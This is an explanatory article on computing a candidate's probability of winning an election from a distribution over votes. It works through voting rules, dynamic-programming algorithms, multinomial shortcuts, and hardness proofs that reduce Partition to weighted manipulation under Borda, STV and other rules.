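# Computing a candidate's probability of winning from a distribution over votes, and the voting rules that make it intractable

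## What does it mean to compute a candidate's probability of winning?

The evaluation problem is to compute the probability that a particular candidate wins, from a set of candidates, a voting rule and a probability distribution over the ways people might vote. The problem belongs to computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science that studies how much computation collective decisions require. Ordinary vote counting is the special case in which one set of ballots has probability 1, and it is computationally easy for most widely used rules.

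Votes can be uncertain for several reasons. *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty* (Hazon, Aumann and colleagues, 2012) cites ballots lost on an unreliable network and the cost of asking every voter. In these cases, past voting data or a sample can supply the probabilities. *Complexity of Election Evaluation and Probabilistic Robustness* (Baumeister and Hogrebe, 2020) adds election forecasts from polls or social networks. It also considers a complete count that may have been corrupted, where the probability measures how safe the declared victory is.

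### Elections, profiles and voting rules

An election has *m* candidates and *n* voters. Each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst. The list of these rankings, one for each voter, is a profile, and a voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a winner. As an example, take nine voters and three candidates, A, B and C:

- four voters rank A > C > B
- three voters rank B > C > A
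- two voters rank C > B > A

The choice of rule decides which of the three wins.

| Rule | How it works | Result with the nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | One point for each first place | A wins with 4 points, against 3 for B and 2 for C |
| *k*-approval | One point for each place among the top *k* | For *k* = 2, C wins with 9 points, against 5 for B and 4 for A |
| Veto | One point for every place except the last | C wins with 9 points, since nobody ranks C last |
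| *k*-veto | One point for every place except the last *k* | For *k* = 2, A wins, because with three candidates only first places score |
| Borda | *m*−1 points for a first place, *m*−2 for a second, and so on down to 0 | C wins with 11 points, against 8 each for A and B |
| Condorcet | The winner must beat every other candidate head to head | C wins, 5–4 against A and 6–3 against B |
| Copeland | Head-to-head wins minus losses | C wins with +2, against 0 for B and −2 for A |
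| Maximin | Number of supporters in the candidate's worst head-to-head contest | C wins with 5, against 4 for A and 3 for B |
| STV (single transferable vote) | The candidate with the fewest first places drops out and those votes pass to the next choice, round by round | C drops out, both of C's votes pass to B, and B beats A 5–4 |

The rules from plurality to Borda are positional scoring rules. Each assigns points to the positions in a ranking, and a lower position never gets more points than a higher one. Plurality uses (1, 0, …, 0) and veto uses (1, …, 1, 0). With *m* candidates, *k*-veto is the same rule as (*m*−*k*)-approval. Having both names is useful because the theory keeps *k* fixed while the number of candidates grows, and *k*-approval and *k*-veto then behave differently.

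A Condorcet winner need not exist. If three voters rank a > b > c, c > a > b and b > c > a, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Some elections give voters weights, as a shareholders' meeting does. A voter of weight 5 counts as five voters with the same ranking.

### The problem and its two forms

A scenario is one profile that might occur, made by picking one possible ranking for each voter. For a candidate *c*, the evaluation problem asks for

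Pr[*c* wins] = the sum of Pr[*R*] over all scenarios *R* in which the rule elects *c*.

If the voters choose independently of one another, the probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of its rankings.

The question also has a yes/no version: is the probability that *c* wins greater than a given number *r* between 0 and 1? Conitzer and Sandholm introduced this older version in 2002, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, while studying strategic voting. With *r* = 0, it becomes the chance question of whether *c* can win at all.

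Anyone who can compute the probability can compare it with *r*. Conversely, one can find the probability from such comparisons by bisection, testing whether it exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on until only one possible value remains. Hogrebe (2022) proved in *From Elections to Tournaments* that, for the main models of independent voters, a fast method for either problem yields a fast method for the other. This equivalence requires a method that handles every threshold, and the chance question alone can be much easier than the full problem.

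### Ways to describe the uncertainty

Four descriptions of the distribution recur in the literature, all with independent voters:

- **Explicit model.** The input lists each voter's possible rankings together with their probabilities.
- **Uncertain turnout.** Each voter's ranking is certain, but the voter takes part only with a given probability; Imber and Kimelfeld (2021), in *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters*, studied this model.
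- **Partial rankings.** The input says how each voter orders some pairs of candidates and leaves the other pairs open, and every completion (every full ranking that agrees with the known part) is equally likely.
- **Random errors.** In the Mallows model each voter has a reference ranking, and the probability of any other ranking shrinks by a fixed factor for each swap of neighbouring candidates that separates the two.

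The form of the input matters because computer scientists judge an algorithm's running time relative to the length of its input. An unrestricted distribution needs a separate probability for every combination of votes, which means 2ⁿ numbers for n voters even with only two candidates. Conitzer and Sandholm observe that an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the number of voters could then count as efficient because its input is so long.

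The explicit model can express any distribution with independent voters, but Baumeister and Hogrebe note that it may need lists of exponential length to do so. For example, if nothing is known about a voter's opinion of ten candidates, the partial ranking is empty, while the explicit model must list all 10! = 3,628,800 rankings. A method that is fast for explicit lists may therefore be useless for partial rankings or random errors, because writing out the list is already too much work.

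### An example with three voters and four candidates

Hazon and colleagues illustrate the explicit model with candidates c1 to c4 and three voters:

- Voter 1 ranks c1 > c2 > c3 > c4 with probability 1/3, c2 > c1 > c3 > c4 with probability 1/2, and c3 > c1 > c2 > c4 with probability 1/6.
- Voter 2 ranks c4 > c2 > c1 > c3 with probability 3/4 and c2 > c1 > c3 > c4 with probability 1/4.
- Voter 3 ranks c4 > c2 > c3 > c1 with probability 9/10 and c3 > c1 > c4 > c2 with probability 1/10.

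There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 scenarios. No voter has two possible rankings with the same first choice, so the three first choices identify a scenario.

| First choices of voters 1, 2, 3 | Probability | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c4, c4 | 0.2250 | c4 | c2 and c4 tie |
| c2, c4, c4 | 0.3375 | c4 | c2 |
| c3, c4, c4 | 0.1125 | c4 | c4 |
| c1, c2, c4 | 0.0750 | c1, c2 and c4 tie | c2 |
| c2, c2, c4 | 0.1125 | c2 | c2 |
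| c3, c2, c4 | 0.0375 | c2, c3 and c4 tie | c2 |
| c1, c4, c3 | 0.0250 | c1, c3 and c4 tie | c1 |
| c2, c4, c3 | 0.0375 | c2, c3 and c4 tie | c1 and c2 tie |
| c3, c4, c3 | 0.0125 | c3 | c3 |
| c1, c2, c3 | 0.0083 | c1, c2 and c3 tie | c1 |
| c2, c2, c3 | 0.0125 | c2 | c1 and c2 tie |
| c3, c2, c3 | 0.0042 | c3 | c3 |

Under plurality, c4 wins outright when voters 2 and 3 both rank c4 first, whatever voter 1 does. This happens with probability 3/4 × 9/10 = 0.675. In four other scenarios, c4 is in a three-way tie, with a total probability of 0.075 + 0.0375 + 0.025 + 0.0375 = 0.175. If a random draw settles ties, c4 wins each tie with probability 1/3, which adds 0.058 and brings c4's probability of winning to 0.733. The probabilities for the other candidates are 0.178 for c2, 0.053 for c3 and 0.036 for c1.

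Under Borda, c2 is the favourite, with probability 0.7 against 0.225 for c4. In the most likely scenario, shown in the second row, two of the three voters rank c4 first, but voter 1 ranks c4 last, as in all of voter 1's possible rankings, so c4 gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points. Voter 1 ranks c2 first and the other two voters rank c2 second, so c2 wins with 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. Under Copeland, c4 is the favourite again, with probability 0.675, because two voters out of three are enough to win every head-to-head contest. The beliefs about the voters are the same in each case, so a statement that a candidate has "a 70% chance" is incomplete without the voting rule.

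### Ties, and candidates who can or must win

The probability of 0.733 assumes that a random draw breaks ties. Hazon and colleagues also allow a fixed order of priority among the candidates (lexicographic tie-breaking). The probability rises to 0.85 if c4 is first in that order, and so wins all the ties, and falls to 0.675 if c4 is last.

Other authors do not break ties. Under the co-winner convention every tied candidate counts as a winner, and under the unique-winner convention none does. In the example, c4's probability of winning is again 0.85 with co-winners and 0.675 with unique winners, but the four candidates' probabilities no longer add up to 1. They add up to 1.367 with co-winners and 0.817 with unique winners. Hogrebe considers this a defect of both conventions when the aim is to determine probabilities, and he extends his co-winner results to tie-breaking by random draw and by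 fixed priority.

Whether a tie counts as a win seldom matters for the theory. In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang leave tie-breaking undefined because their results hold either way. Hogrebe found one exception, in elections with partial rankings and a small fixed number of voters, where the unique-winner version can be trivial while the co-winner version is hard. Ties are also rare in large electorates under the distributions researchers usually study.

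Without probabilities, we can still use the weaker notions of possible and necessary winners. *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation* (Walsh, 2007), following Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang, defines them for votes that are only partly known. A possible winner wins in at least one completion of the known votes, and a necessary winner wins in every completion. These notions barely distinguish the candidates in the twelve scenarios above. Under plurality, all four are possible winners if ties count as wins, and none is a necessary winner. If ties don't count, c1 is no longer a possible winner, because it wins only in ties. Hogrebe cites this weak discrimination between candidates as a reason for wanting the probability itself, which ranks them.

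### Why listing the scenarios fails

Brute force is easy for the twelve scenarios in the table above, but *n* voters with *l* possible rankings each produce *l*ⁿ scenarios. For the 100 members of the United States Senate with two possible rankings each, that makes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Hogrebe calculates that a computer checking 10¹² scenarios a second would need just over 40 billion years, almost three times the age of the universe. Yet the input is only 200 rankings and 200 probabilities, which fit on a few pages.

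This rules out checking the scenarios one by one, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because another method might not need to. If 100 voters each toss a fair coin to choose between two candidates, there are again 2¹⁰⁰ scenarios, yet we can compute the probability that the first candidate gets more than half the votes from a short sum of binomial coefficients. Showing that a problem has no such shortcut, or at least that we shouldn't expect one, requires a different kind of argument.

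### P, NP, #P and proofs of hardness

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the number of steps needed in the worst case grows with the length of the input. A method runs in polynomial time, the usual formal meaning of "fast", if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. This measure is rough because it ignores constant factors, however large, and because a method that is slow in the worst case may be fast on the inputs people meet in practice.

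P is the class of yes/no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Under the explicit model, the chance question is in NP for any rule whose winner is easy to compute. The evidence is a single scenario in which *c* wins, which can be checked by applying the rule once. A "no" has no obvious short proof, because it means that *c* loses in every scenario. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question, but most researchers believe they are not.

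Computer scientists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. Any fast method for Y would then solve X as well, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook found the first NP-complete problem in 1971, which is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Since then, researchers have usually proved that a new problem is NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would make P equal to NP.

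The answer to the evaluation problem is a number, so we classify its difficulty using a complexity class for counting problems. Leslie Valiant introduced this class, #P (pronounced "sharp P"), in 1979. For each problem in NP of deciding whether a solution exists, #P contains the problem of counting the solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it, used as a subroutine as often as necessary, would let us solve every problem in #P quickly.

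Counting solutions can be far harder than deciding whether one exists. Suppose there are as many jobs as workers, and each worker is qualified for some of the jobs. A fast method can decide whether there is a perfect matching, which gives every worker a different suitable job. But Valiant proved that counting the perfect matchings, which is the same as computing the permanent of a table of zeros and ones, is #P-hard. Seinosuke Toda showed in 1991 that, with the answer to a single #P question, a polynomial-time method can solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with P and NP at its lowest levels.

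*An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) shows a similar gap for a plurality voter who knows only part of the other voters' preferences. Choosing a ballot by its average result over all completions of those preferences is #P-hard, but choosing one for the worst case is a network-flow problem solvable in polynomial time.

Suppose each of *n* voters has two equally likely rankings and a fixed priority order breaks ties. Every scenario then has probability 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the probability that *c* wins by 2ⁿ gives the number of scenarios in which *c* wins. If those scenarios correspond one for one to the solutions of a #P-hard counting problem, computing the probability is also #P-hard, even though the result is a fraction rather than a count. Most hardness proofs for the evaluation problem consist mainly of constructing an election with this correspondence.

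A proof of intractability concerns all inputs of a given kind, with no limit on the number of voters or candidates unless the theorem states one. Fast methods may still exist for restricted inputs, and the most useful restriction is a small number of candidates.

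## When can the exact probability be computed quickly?

If the number of candidates is small and fixed, a computer can find the exact winning probability in polynomial time under all the common voting rules. Hazon and colleagues proved this for the explicit model. Their algorithm works because the winner depends on how many people cast each vote, not on who cast it. Under plurality, 100 voters and three candidates give up to 3¹⁰⁰ scenarios, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, but only 5,151 different vote totals.

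### Adding one voter at a time

The algorithm is an example of dynamic programming, a technique that solves small versions of a problem first and stores the answers for use in larger ones. It keeps a table of every vote total that can occur among the voters counted so far, together with the probability of each total. For plurality it has four steps:

1. Start with no voters. Every candidate has zero votes, with probability 1.
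2. Take the next voter. For each total in the table and each ranking on the voter's list, find the new total that the ranking produces. Multiply the probability of the old total by the probability of the ranking, and add the product to the entry for the new total.
3. Repeat step 2 until no voters are left.
4. Add up the probabilities of the totals with which the candidate wins.

Hazon and colleagues illustrate this with two voters and three candidates. Voter 1 votes for c1 with probability 1/2, for c2 with probability 1/3 and for c3 with probability 1/6. Voter 2 votes for c1 with probability 1/4 and for c2 with probability 3/4. After voter 1, the table has three entries, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Voter 2 turns them into five:

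| Votes for c1, c2, c3 | Probability | Contribution to c1's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 11/24 | 11/48 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24 | 1/48 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/6 × 3/4 = 1/8 | 0 |

A random draw settles ties here, so c1 receives half the probability of each total in which it ties with one rival. Its chance of winning is 1/8 + 11/48 + 1/48 = 3/8. The saving comes from merging scenarios that lead to the same total. For example, the second row combines the two scenarios in which c1 and c2 get one vote each. With two voters, merging reduces six scenarios to five totals. With 100 voters, a single entry can represent an enormous number of scenarios.

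Induction on the number of voters proves the method correct. Every scenario for *i* + 1 voters consists of a scenario for the first *i* voters and one ranking from the next voter, so a table that covers all scenarios for *i* voters can be extended to cover all scenarios for *i* + 1. Step 2 can multiply the probabilities because the voters are independent. If the next voter's choice depended on who had voted for whom earlier, the totals alone would not be enough to compute the next table.

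The running time depends on the size of the table. A plurality total is a way of dividing *n* votes among *m* candidates, and there are C(*n*+*m*−1, *m*−1) such totals. Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. For 100 voters and three candidates, C(102, 2) = 102 × 101 / 2 = 5,151. The tables for 0 to 99 voters have at most 171,700 entries in total. If each voter has three possible first choices, step 2 takes at most 515,100 updates, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. The program needs only the current table and the next one in memory.

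### What the table has to record under each rule

Other rules depend on more than first places. Hazon and colleagues set two conditions for a usable summary of the votes. It must be possible to find the winner quickly from the summary of all *n* votes, and to update the summary quickly when one more ranking arrives. The table below gives a suitable summary for each rule and an upper limit on the number of possible summaries. The last column gives this limit for 100 voters and four candidates.

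| Rule | Summary | Upper limit | 100 voters, 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places of each candidate | C(*n*+*m*−1, *m*−1) | 176,851 |
| *k*-approval | Points of each candidate | C(*nk*+*m*−1, *m*−1) | 1,373,701 for *k* = 2 |
| Borda | Points of each candidate | C(*nm*(*m*−1)/2+*m*−1, *m*−1) | 36,361,101 |
| Copeland, Maximin | Supporters of one candidate in each pair | (*n*+1) to the power *m*(*m*−1)/2 | about 10¹² |
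| STV, five or more candidates | For each candidate and each set of rivals, voters who prefer the candidate to the whole set | (*n*+1) to the power *m*·2^(*m*−1) | – |
| STV, up to four candidates | Voters with each possible ranking | C(*n*+*m*!−1, *m*!−1) | about 5 × 10²⁴ |

The limits are loose because many of the combinations they allow cannot occur. Under Borda, for instance, 100 voters distribute 600 points among four candidates, but no candidate can receive more than 300.

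STV needs the largest summary because votes move to later choices as candidates drop out. In each round, a candidate has the votes of everyone who prefers that candidate to all the others still in the race. In the earlier example with nine voters, A starts with the four voters who prefer A to both B and C. Once C drops out, A has the four voters who prefer A to B, and B has the five who prefer B to A. A list of these counts for each candidate against every set of rivals is therefore enough to run all the rounds.

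*Evaluation of Election Outcomes under Uncertainty* (Hazon, Aumann and colleagues, 2008), the first version of this work, counted the voters with each complete ranking instead. The later version took the counts by subset from Chevaleyre and colleagues, who studied how compactly one can summarise the votes of part of an electorate. Counting by subset reduces the summary from 3,628,800 numbers to 5,120 with ten candidates but increases it from 24 to 32 with four, so counting complete rankings is better for elections with few candidates.

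When the number of candidates is fixed, counting complete rankings also works for any other rule that treats all voters alike and has an easily computed winner.

The exact probability can still be computed quickly when voters have moderate weights. If the weights are at most some fixed power of *n*, the number of possible totals remains polynomial. Very large weights can give nearly every scenario a different total, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem can then be NP-hard even with a few candidates. *High-Resolution Tensor-Network Fourier Methods for Exponentially Compressed Non-Gaussian Aggregate Distributions* (2026) describes the same difficulty for weighted sums outside voting, where the computation needed to add one component at a time depends on the number of distinct intermediate totals. This makes the method impractical for weights with no common unit.

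### Why the number of candidates has to be fixed

For a fixed number of candidates *m*, the number of plurality totals grows polynomially, like *n* to the power *m*−1, so growth is quadratic with three candidates and cubic with four. The growth is no longer polynomial if *m* can increase with the size of the election. Hazon and colleagues give the example of a group that chooses a leader from among its members, where *m* = *n*. The number of totals then nearly quadruples with each new member, reaching about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ for a group of 100.

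The method can also be impractical when the number of candidates is fixed but large. Hazon and colleagues' example of a fixed number is a group choosing the hour of the day for a meeting, which always has 24 candidates. The algorithm is polynomial in this case, but its running time can grow like the 24th power of the number of voters, and 100 voters could produce about 5 × 10²⁴ combinations of vote totals. Such problems belong to the complexity class XP, in which the running time is polynomial for each fixed value of a parameter (here, the number of candidates), but the power may rise with the parameter.

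The problem is also easy when the number of voters is fixed, because a computer can check every scenario. Three voters with 50 possible rankings each produce 50³ = 125,000 scenarios, which is manageable even with hundreds of candidates. In general, *n* voters with *l* possible rankings each produce *l*ⁿ scenarios, which is polynomial in *l* when *n* is constant. This method needs a short, explicit list of each voter's possible rankings, so it may fail for partial rankings.

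### How many voters the algorithm can handle

Hazon and colleagues tested a C++ implementation for plurality with equally weighted voters on a PC with 8 GB of memory. They expected far fewer totals to occur than the theoretical limit allows, because a voter with only a few possible choices cannot contribute to every total.

The experiments used artificial voters, generated in two ways. In the uniform method, the program picked *l* candidates at random for each voter and gave each one probability 1/*l*. In the normal method, it arranged the candidates in a fixed order, as if from left to right, and picked one at random as the voter's favourite. It then added the *l* − 1 nearest candidates and set the probabilities from a bell curve centred on the favourite. *Social Interactions under Uncertainty in Multi Agent Systems* (Hazon, 2010) gives an example with six candidates and *l* = 3, in which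 the favourite gets 0.43 and the candidates on either side get 0.285 each. This method resembles the single-peaked preferences of political theory, where support for a candidate falls with distance from the voter's ideal point.

A first set of runs had 20 to 100 voters, five or six candidates and *l* = 3. The normal method produced fewer totals than the uniform one because it spreads the votes less widely. A smaller share of the theoretically possible totals occurred with six candidates than with five, but the share hardly changed with the number of voters. A second set, with five candidates and normal probabilities, varied *l* from 2 to 5. The share rose with *l* and reached 100% at *l* = 5, where any voter might choose any candidate.

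The last set measured how large an election the program could handle before it ran out of memory, with normal probabilities and *l* = 2:

| Candidates | Voters | Possible totals | Totals that occurred | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,100 | 223,045,351 | about 47.3 million | 21.2% | 111,183 s (31 hours) |
| 5 | 400 | 1,093,567,501 | about 93.5 million | 8.6% | 338,200 s (94 hours) |
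| 6 | 140 | 498,187,404 | about 18.1 million | 3.6% | 4,756 s (79 minutes) |
| 7 | 100 | 1,705,904,746 | about 22.4 million | 1.3% | 3,792 s (63 minutes) |

Hazon and colleagues conclude that the method can cope with realistic electorates such as the United States Senate or the Israeli Knesset, which has 120 members. Their experiments used favourable conditions, in which each voter had only two possible choices, the fewest that leave any uncertainty, and the two were neighbours in the fixed order. If 100 voters could each choose any of seven candidates, all 1.7 billion totals would be possible, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 13.6 GB, more than the test machine's memory. The experiments also leave out Borda, Copeland and STV, which need larger summaries.

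The statisticians Lin, Wang and Hong (2022), in *The Poisson Multinomial Distribution and Its Applications in Voting Theory, Ecological Inference*, studied the distribution of plurality totals when every voter has different probabilities. We can represent a voter who chooses candidates 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ by the expression *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + *p*₃*x*₃. If we multiply the expressions for all the voters, the coefficient of *x*₁²*x*₂⁴*x*₃⁴ is the probability that the candidates receive 2, 4 and 4 votes. The algorithm of Hazon and colleagues in effect multiplies these expressions one voter at a time. Lin and colleagues instead evaluate the whole product at many points and recover all the coefficients at once, using a fast Fourier transform.

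In an example with ten voters and three candidates, the candidates win outright with probabilities 0.109, 0.345 and 0.373. The remaining 0.173 is the probability of a tie for first place. The most likely single result is 2, 4 and 4 votes, a tie that has probability 0.0864.

On a server with 128 processor cores, the Fourier method took about 16 seconds for 60 voters and four candidates, and about 100 seconds for 40 voters and five candidates. But for *n* voters and *m* candidates, it fills an array with (*n*+1) to the power *m*−1 entries, many of them for impossible totals. Lin and colleagues consider 15 voters and eight candidates too demanding, because the array then has 16⁷, or about 268 million, entries. Only 170,544 of these totals are possible, so adding one voter at a time would be easy, with a table smaller than the arrays in the experiments above.

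Fourier methods work better with two candidates, where the array has no wasted entries. One candidate's total is like the number of heads in *n* tosses of differently biased coins. *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (2026) computes the probability of a large deviation from the average in time proportional to *n* log *n* for a special case of this distribution that arises in analyzing randomized experiments.

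### When all the voters have the same probabilities

Plurality has a second easy case, which does not require a small number of candidates. Suppose every voter independently votes for candidate *j* with the same probability *p*ⱼ. The totals then follow the multinomial distribution, in which the probability of *n*₁ votes for candidate 1, *n*₂ for candidate 2 and so on is

*n*! × (*p*₁^*n*₁ / *n*₁!) × (*p*₂^*n*₂ / *n*₂!) × … × (*p*ₘ^*n*ₘ / *n*ₘ!).

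Apart from *n*!, this is a product with one factor for each candidate, so we can add one candidate at a time instead of one voter at a time. We only have to track how many votes are left.

Candidate *c* wins outright with *s* votes if every rival has at most *s* − 1. For each rival *j*, write down the exponential series of *p*ⱼ*x* and cut it off after the power *s* − 1:

*E*ⱼ(*x*) = 1 + *p*ⱼ*x* + (*p*ⱼ*x*)²/2! + … + (*p*ⱼ*x*)^(*s*−1)/(*s*−1)!

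The power of *x* records the number of votes for *j*, and the cut removes every case in which *j* has *s* votes or more. The rivals must share the other *n* − *s* votes, so we multiply their series together and read off the coefficient of *x*^(*n*−*s*). Then

Pr[*c* wins outright] = *n*! × the sum, over *s* from 1 to *n*, of (*p*꜀^*s* / *s*!) × that coefficient.

Suppose four voters each choose c1, c2 or c3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Then c1 gets all four votes with probability 1/16 and exactly three with probability 1/4. For *s* = 2, the two rivals' series are 1 + *x*/3 and 1 + *x*/6. The coefficient of *x*² in their product is 1/18, which gives 4! × (1/4)/2! × 1/18 = 1/6. Without the cut, the coefficient would be 1/8 and the result 3/8, which includes the cases where c1 ties with a rival at two votes each. One vote is not enough to win, so c1's probability of winning outright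 is 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 23/48, or about 0.48.

Small changes to the method handle ties. If ties are broken by a fixed order of priority, the series for each rival ranked below *c* continues to the power *s*, since *c* wins a tie against that rival. If they are broken by a random draw, a second variable can count the rivals with exactly *s* votes, so that each tie is weighted by *c*'s chance of winning the draw. In the example, the two possible ties have a total probability of 5/24. A random draw gives c1 half of this, which raises its chance of winning to 7/12.

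For outright wins, the calculation needs at most about *mn*³ multiplications and additions. With 100 voters and 100 candidates, this is about 10⁸ operations, compared with the 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ possible totals in the general table. The same method works for veto by counting last places, but *c* wins if every rival has more last places than *c*.

This mathematics is familiar from statistics. *A Representation for Multinomial Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Levin, 1981) obtains multinomial probabilities by treating the counts as independent Poisson variables whose sum is known. The terms of the series above are Poisson probabilities up to a constant factor. The R package *pmultinom*, which cites Levin, computes the probability that every count lies between given limits.

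Bonetti, Cirillo and Ogay (2019), in *Computing the exact distributions of some functions of the ordered multinomial counts*, describe a related method by Corrado. Each candidate has a matrix of the probabilities of moving from one running total of votes to the next. To find the chance that no candidate gets more than *r* votes, one sets to zero every entry that would give a candidate more than *r*, then multiplies the matrices. For example, with three voters and three equally popular candidates, the chance that nobody gets all three votes (*r* = 2) is 0.889. Bonetti and colleagues object that one has to redo the matrices for every value of *r*. This makes the method inconvenient for producing statistical tables, but a winning probability needs at most *n* values of *r*, so the total time is still polynomial.

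The shortcut fails when the probabilities differ from voter to voter. The probability of a given set of totals is then a sum over all the ways of assigning the votes to individual voters, and this sum doesn't split into one factor for each candidate. Computing a candidate's probability of winning under plurality can therefore be hard only when voters have different probabilities.

Plurality becomes easier when the number of different distributions is bounded by a constant, which answers for this rule a question Hazon and colleagues left open. If the voters fall into *d* groups whose members share a distribution, we can use a separate variable for each group and cut off each rival's series where the total number of votes from all groups reaches *s*. The polynomials then have at most (*n*+1)^*d* coefficients, so the calculation takes polynomial time for any fixed *d*, however many candidates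 there are. The problem can therefore be hard under plurality only if both the number of candidates and the number of different distributions grow. Even then, if the only uncertainty is who will vote, Imber and Kimelfeld compute the probability in polynomial time for plurality and veto, although each voter may have a different probability of taking part.

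## How do weights and correlated votes make it hard with three or four candidates?

Even with three candidates, a candidate's probability of winning can be hard to compute if some voters have enormous weights, or if large groups of voters are certain to vote the same way. Conitzer and Sandholm found this while studying whether computational difficulty can protect elections against strategic voting.

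### From strategic voting to winning probabilities

A voter manipulates an election by casting an insincere ballot to get a better result. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a voter prefers Nader to Gore and Gore to Bush, but knows that Nader has too little support to win. This voter does better by ranking Gore first. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that such opportunities exist under every deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners, unless one voter dictates the result.

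In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might still be safe from manipulation in practice if finding the right insincere ballot were computationally hard. The early hardness proofs allowed the number of candidates to grow without limit, but most real elections have only a few, so Conitzer and Sandholm looked for hardness with a small, fixed number of candidates.

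The problem is easy with three or four candidates when all votes have equal weight and the coalition knows how the others will vote. Only the number of coalition members casting each ranking matters, so ten members and three candidates give 3,003 combinations, and a computer can try them all. This leaves two possible sources of difficulty, unequal weights and uncertainty about the other votes.

Conitzer and Sandholm connected the two. In the weighted manipulation problem, we know the votes of everyone outside a coalition and the weight of each member. The question is whether the members can vote so that a candidate *p* wins. For any deterministic rule, we can turn this into an evaluation problem as follows:

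1. Keep the same voters, weights and candidates.
2. Let each outsider cast the known vote with probability 1.
3. Let each coalition member choose among all *m*! rankings uniformly at random, independently of everyone else.
4. Ask whether *p*'s probability of winning is greater than 0.

With *t* members, each combination of the coalition's votes now has probability 1/(*m*!)^*t*, which is positive. So *p* has a positive probability of winning exactly when some combination makes *p* win. Weighted evaluation is therefore NP-hard whenever the manipulation problem is, even when the threshold *r* is 0 and the voters are independent, with each vote either certain or uniformly random.

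### The proof for Borda

Weighted manipulation is hard because the Partition problem is hard. Given whole numbers *k*₁, …, *k*ₜ that add up to 2*K*, Partition asks whether some of them add up to exactly *K*. The answer is yes for 1, 2 and 3, because 1 + 2 = 3, but no for 1, 1 and 4. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that Partition is NP-complete.

Conitzer and Sandholm turn the numbers into a Borda election with candidates *a*, *b* and *p*. In its probabilistic form, the election has these voters:

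- 6*K* − 1 voters who are certain to rank *a* > *b* > *p*
- 6*K* − 1 voters who are certain to rank *b* > *a* > *p*
- for each number *k*ᵢ, one voter of weight 6*k*ᵢ, with all six rankings equally likely

The certain votes give *a* and *b* 18*K* − 3 points each and *p* none. The random voters have a total weight of 12*K*, so *p* gets 24*K* points if they all rank *p* first. We can assume that they all rank *p* first, because a random voter who ranks *p* lower only takes points from *p* and adds points to a rival.

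Each random voter also gives points to the candidate they rank second. If the voters who rank *a* second have the same total weight as those who rank *b* second, each rival gains 6*K* points and finishes with 24*K* − 3, and *p* wins by three points. If the split is unequal, the numbers on one side add up to at least *K* + 1. The rival on that side gains at least 6*K* + 6 points, finishes with at least 24*K* + 3 and beats *p*. So *p* can win only if the numbers can be split equally.

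The table works this out for the two examples, both of which have *K* = 3.

| | Numbers 1, 2, 3 | Numbers 1, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the random voters | 6, 12, 18 | 6, 6, 24 |
| Points for *a* and *b* from the certain votes | 51 each | 51 each |
| Most even split of the second places | 18 and 18 | 24 and 12 |
| Final scores of *p* and the two rivals | 72, 69, 69 | 72, 75, 63 |
| Probability that *p* wins | 2/216 | 0 |

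In the first example, *p* wins in two of the 6³ = 216 scenarios, since the voter of weight 18 can rank either rival second. In general, *p*'s probability of winning is the number of ways to choose numbers that add up to *K*, divided by 6^*t*. Computing the exact probability would therefore show how many solutions the Partition problem has, as well as whether one exists.

### How many candidates each rule needs

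Conitzer and colleagues found the smallest number of candidates at which weighted manipulation becomes NP-hard for each common rule. One of the rules, plurality with runoff, keeps the two candidates with the most first places and then holds a majority vote between them. All the proofs use Partition, and in each one *p* can win only if the coalition can be split into two groups of equal weight.

| Rule | Hard from | What has to balance |
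|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 candidates | Second places for *a* and *b* |
| Veto | 3 candidates | Last places for *a* and *b* |
| STV | 3 candidates | First places for *a* and *p*, so that *b* drops out first |
| Plurality with runoff | 3 candidates | The same as STV |
| Copeland | 4 candidates | The head-to-head contest between *a* and *b* |
| Maximin | 4 candidates | Votes for *p* > *a* > *b* > *c* and for *p* > *b* > *c* > *a* |

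The STV election has 6*K* − 1 certain votes for *b* > *p* > *a*, 4*K* for *a* > *b* > *p* and 4*K* for *p* > *a* > *b*. Each number *kᵢ* becomes a voter of weight 2*kᵢ* whose vote is open. Candidates *a* and *p* each need 2*K* more first places to overtake *b*, and the open votes total only 4*K*. If *b* drops out, its votes pass to *p*, who wins. If *a* drops out, its certain votes pass to *b*, who then has too many for *p* to catch up.

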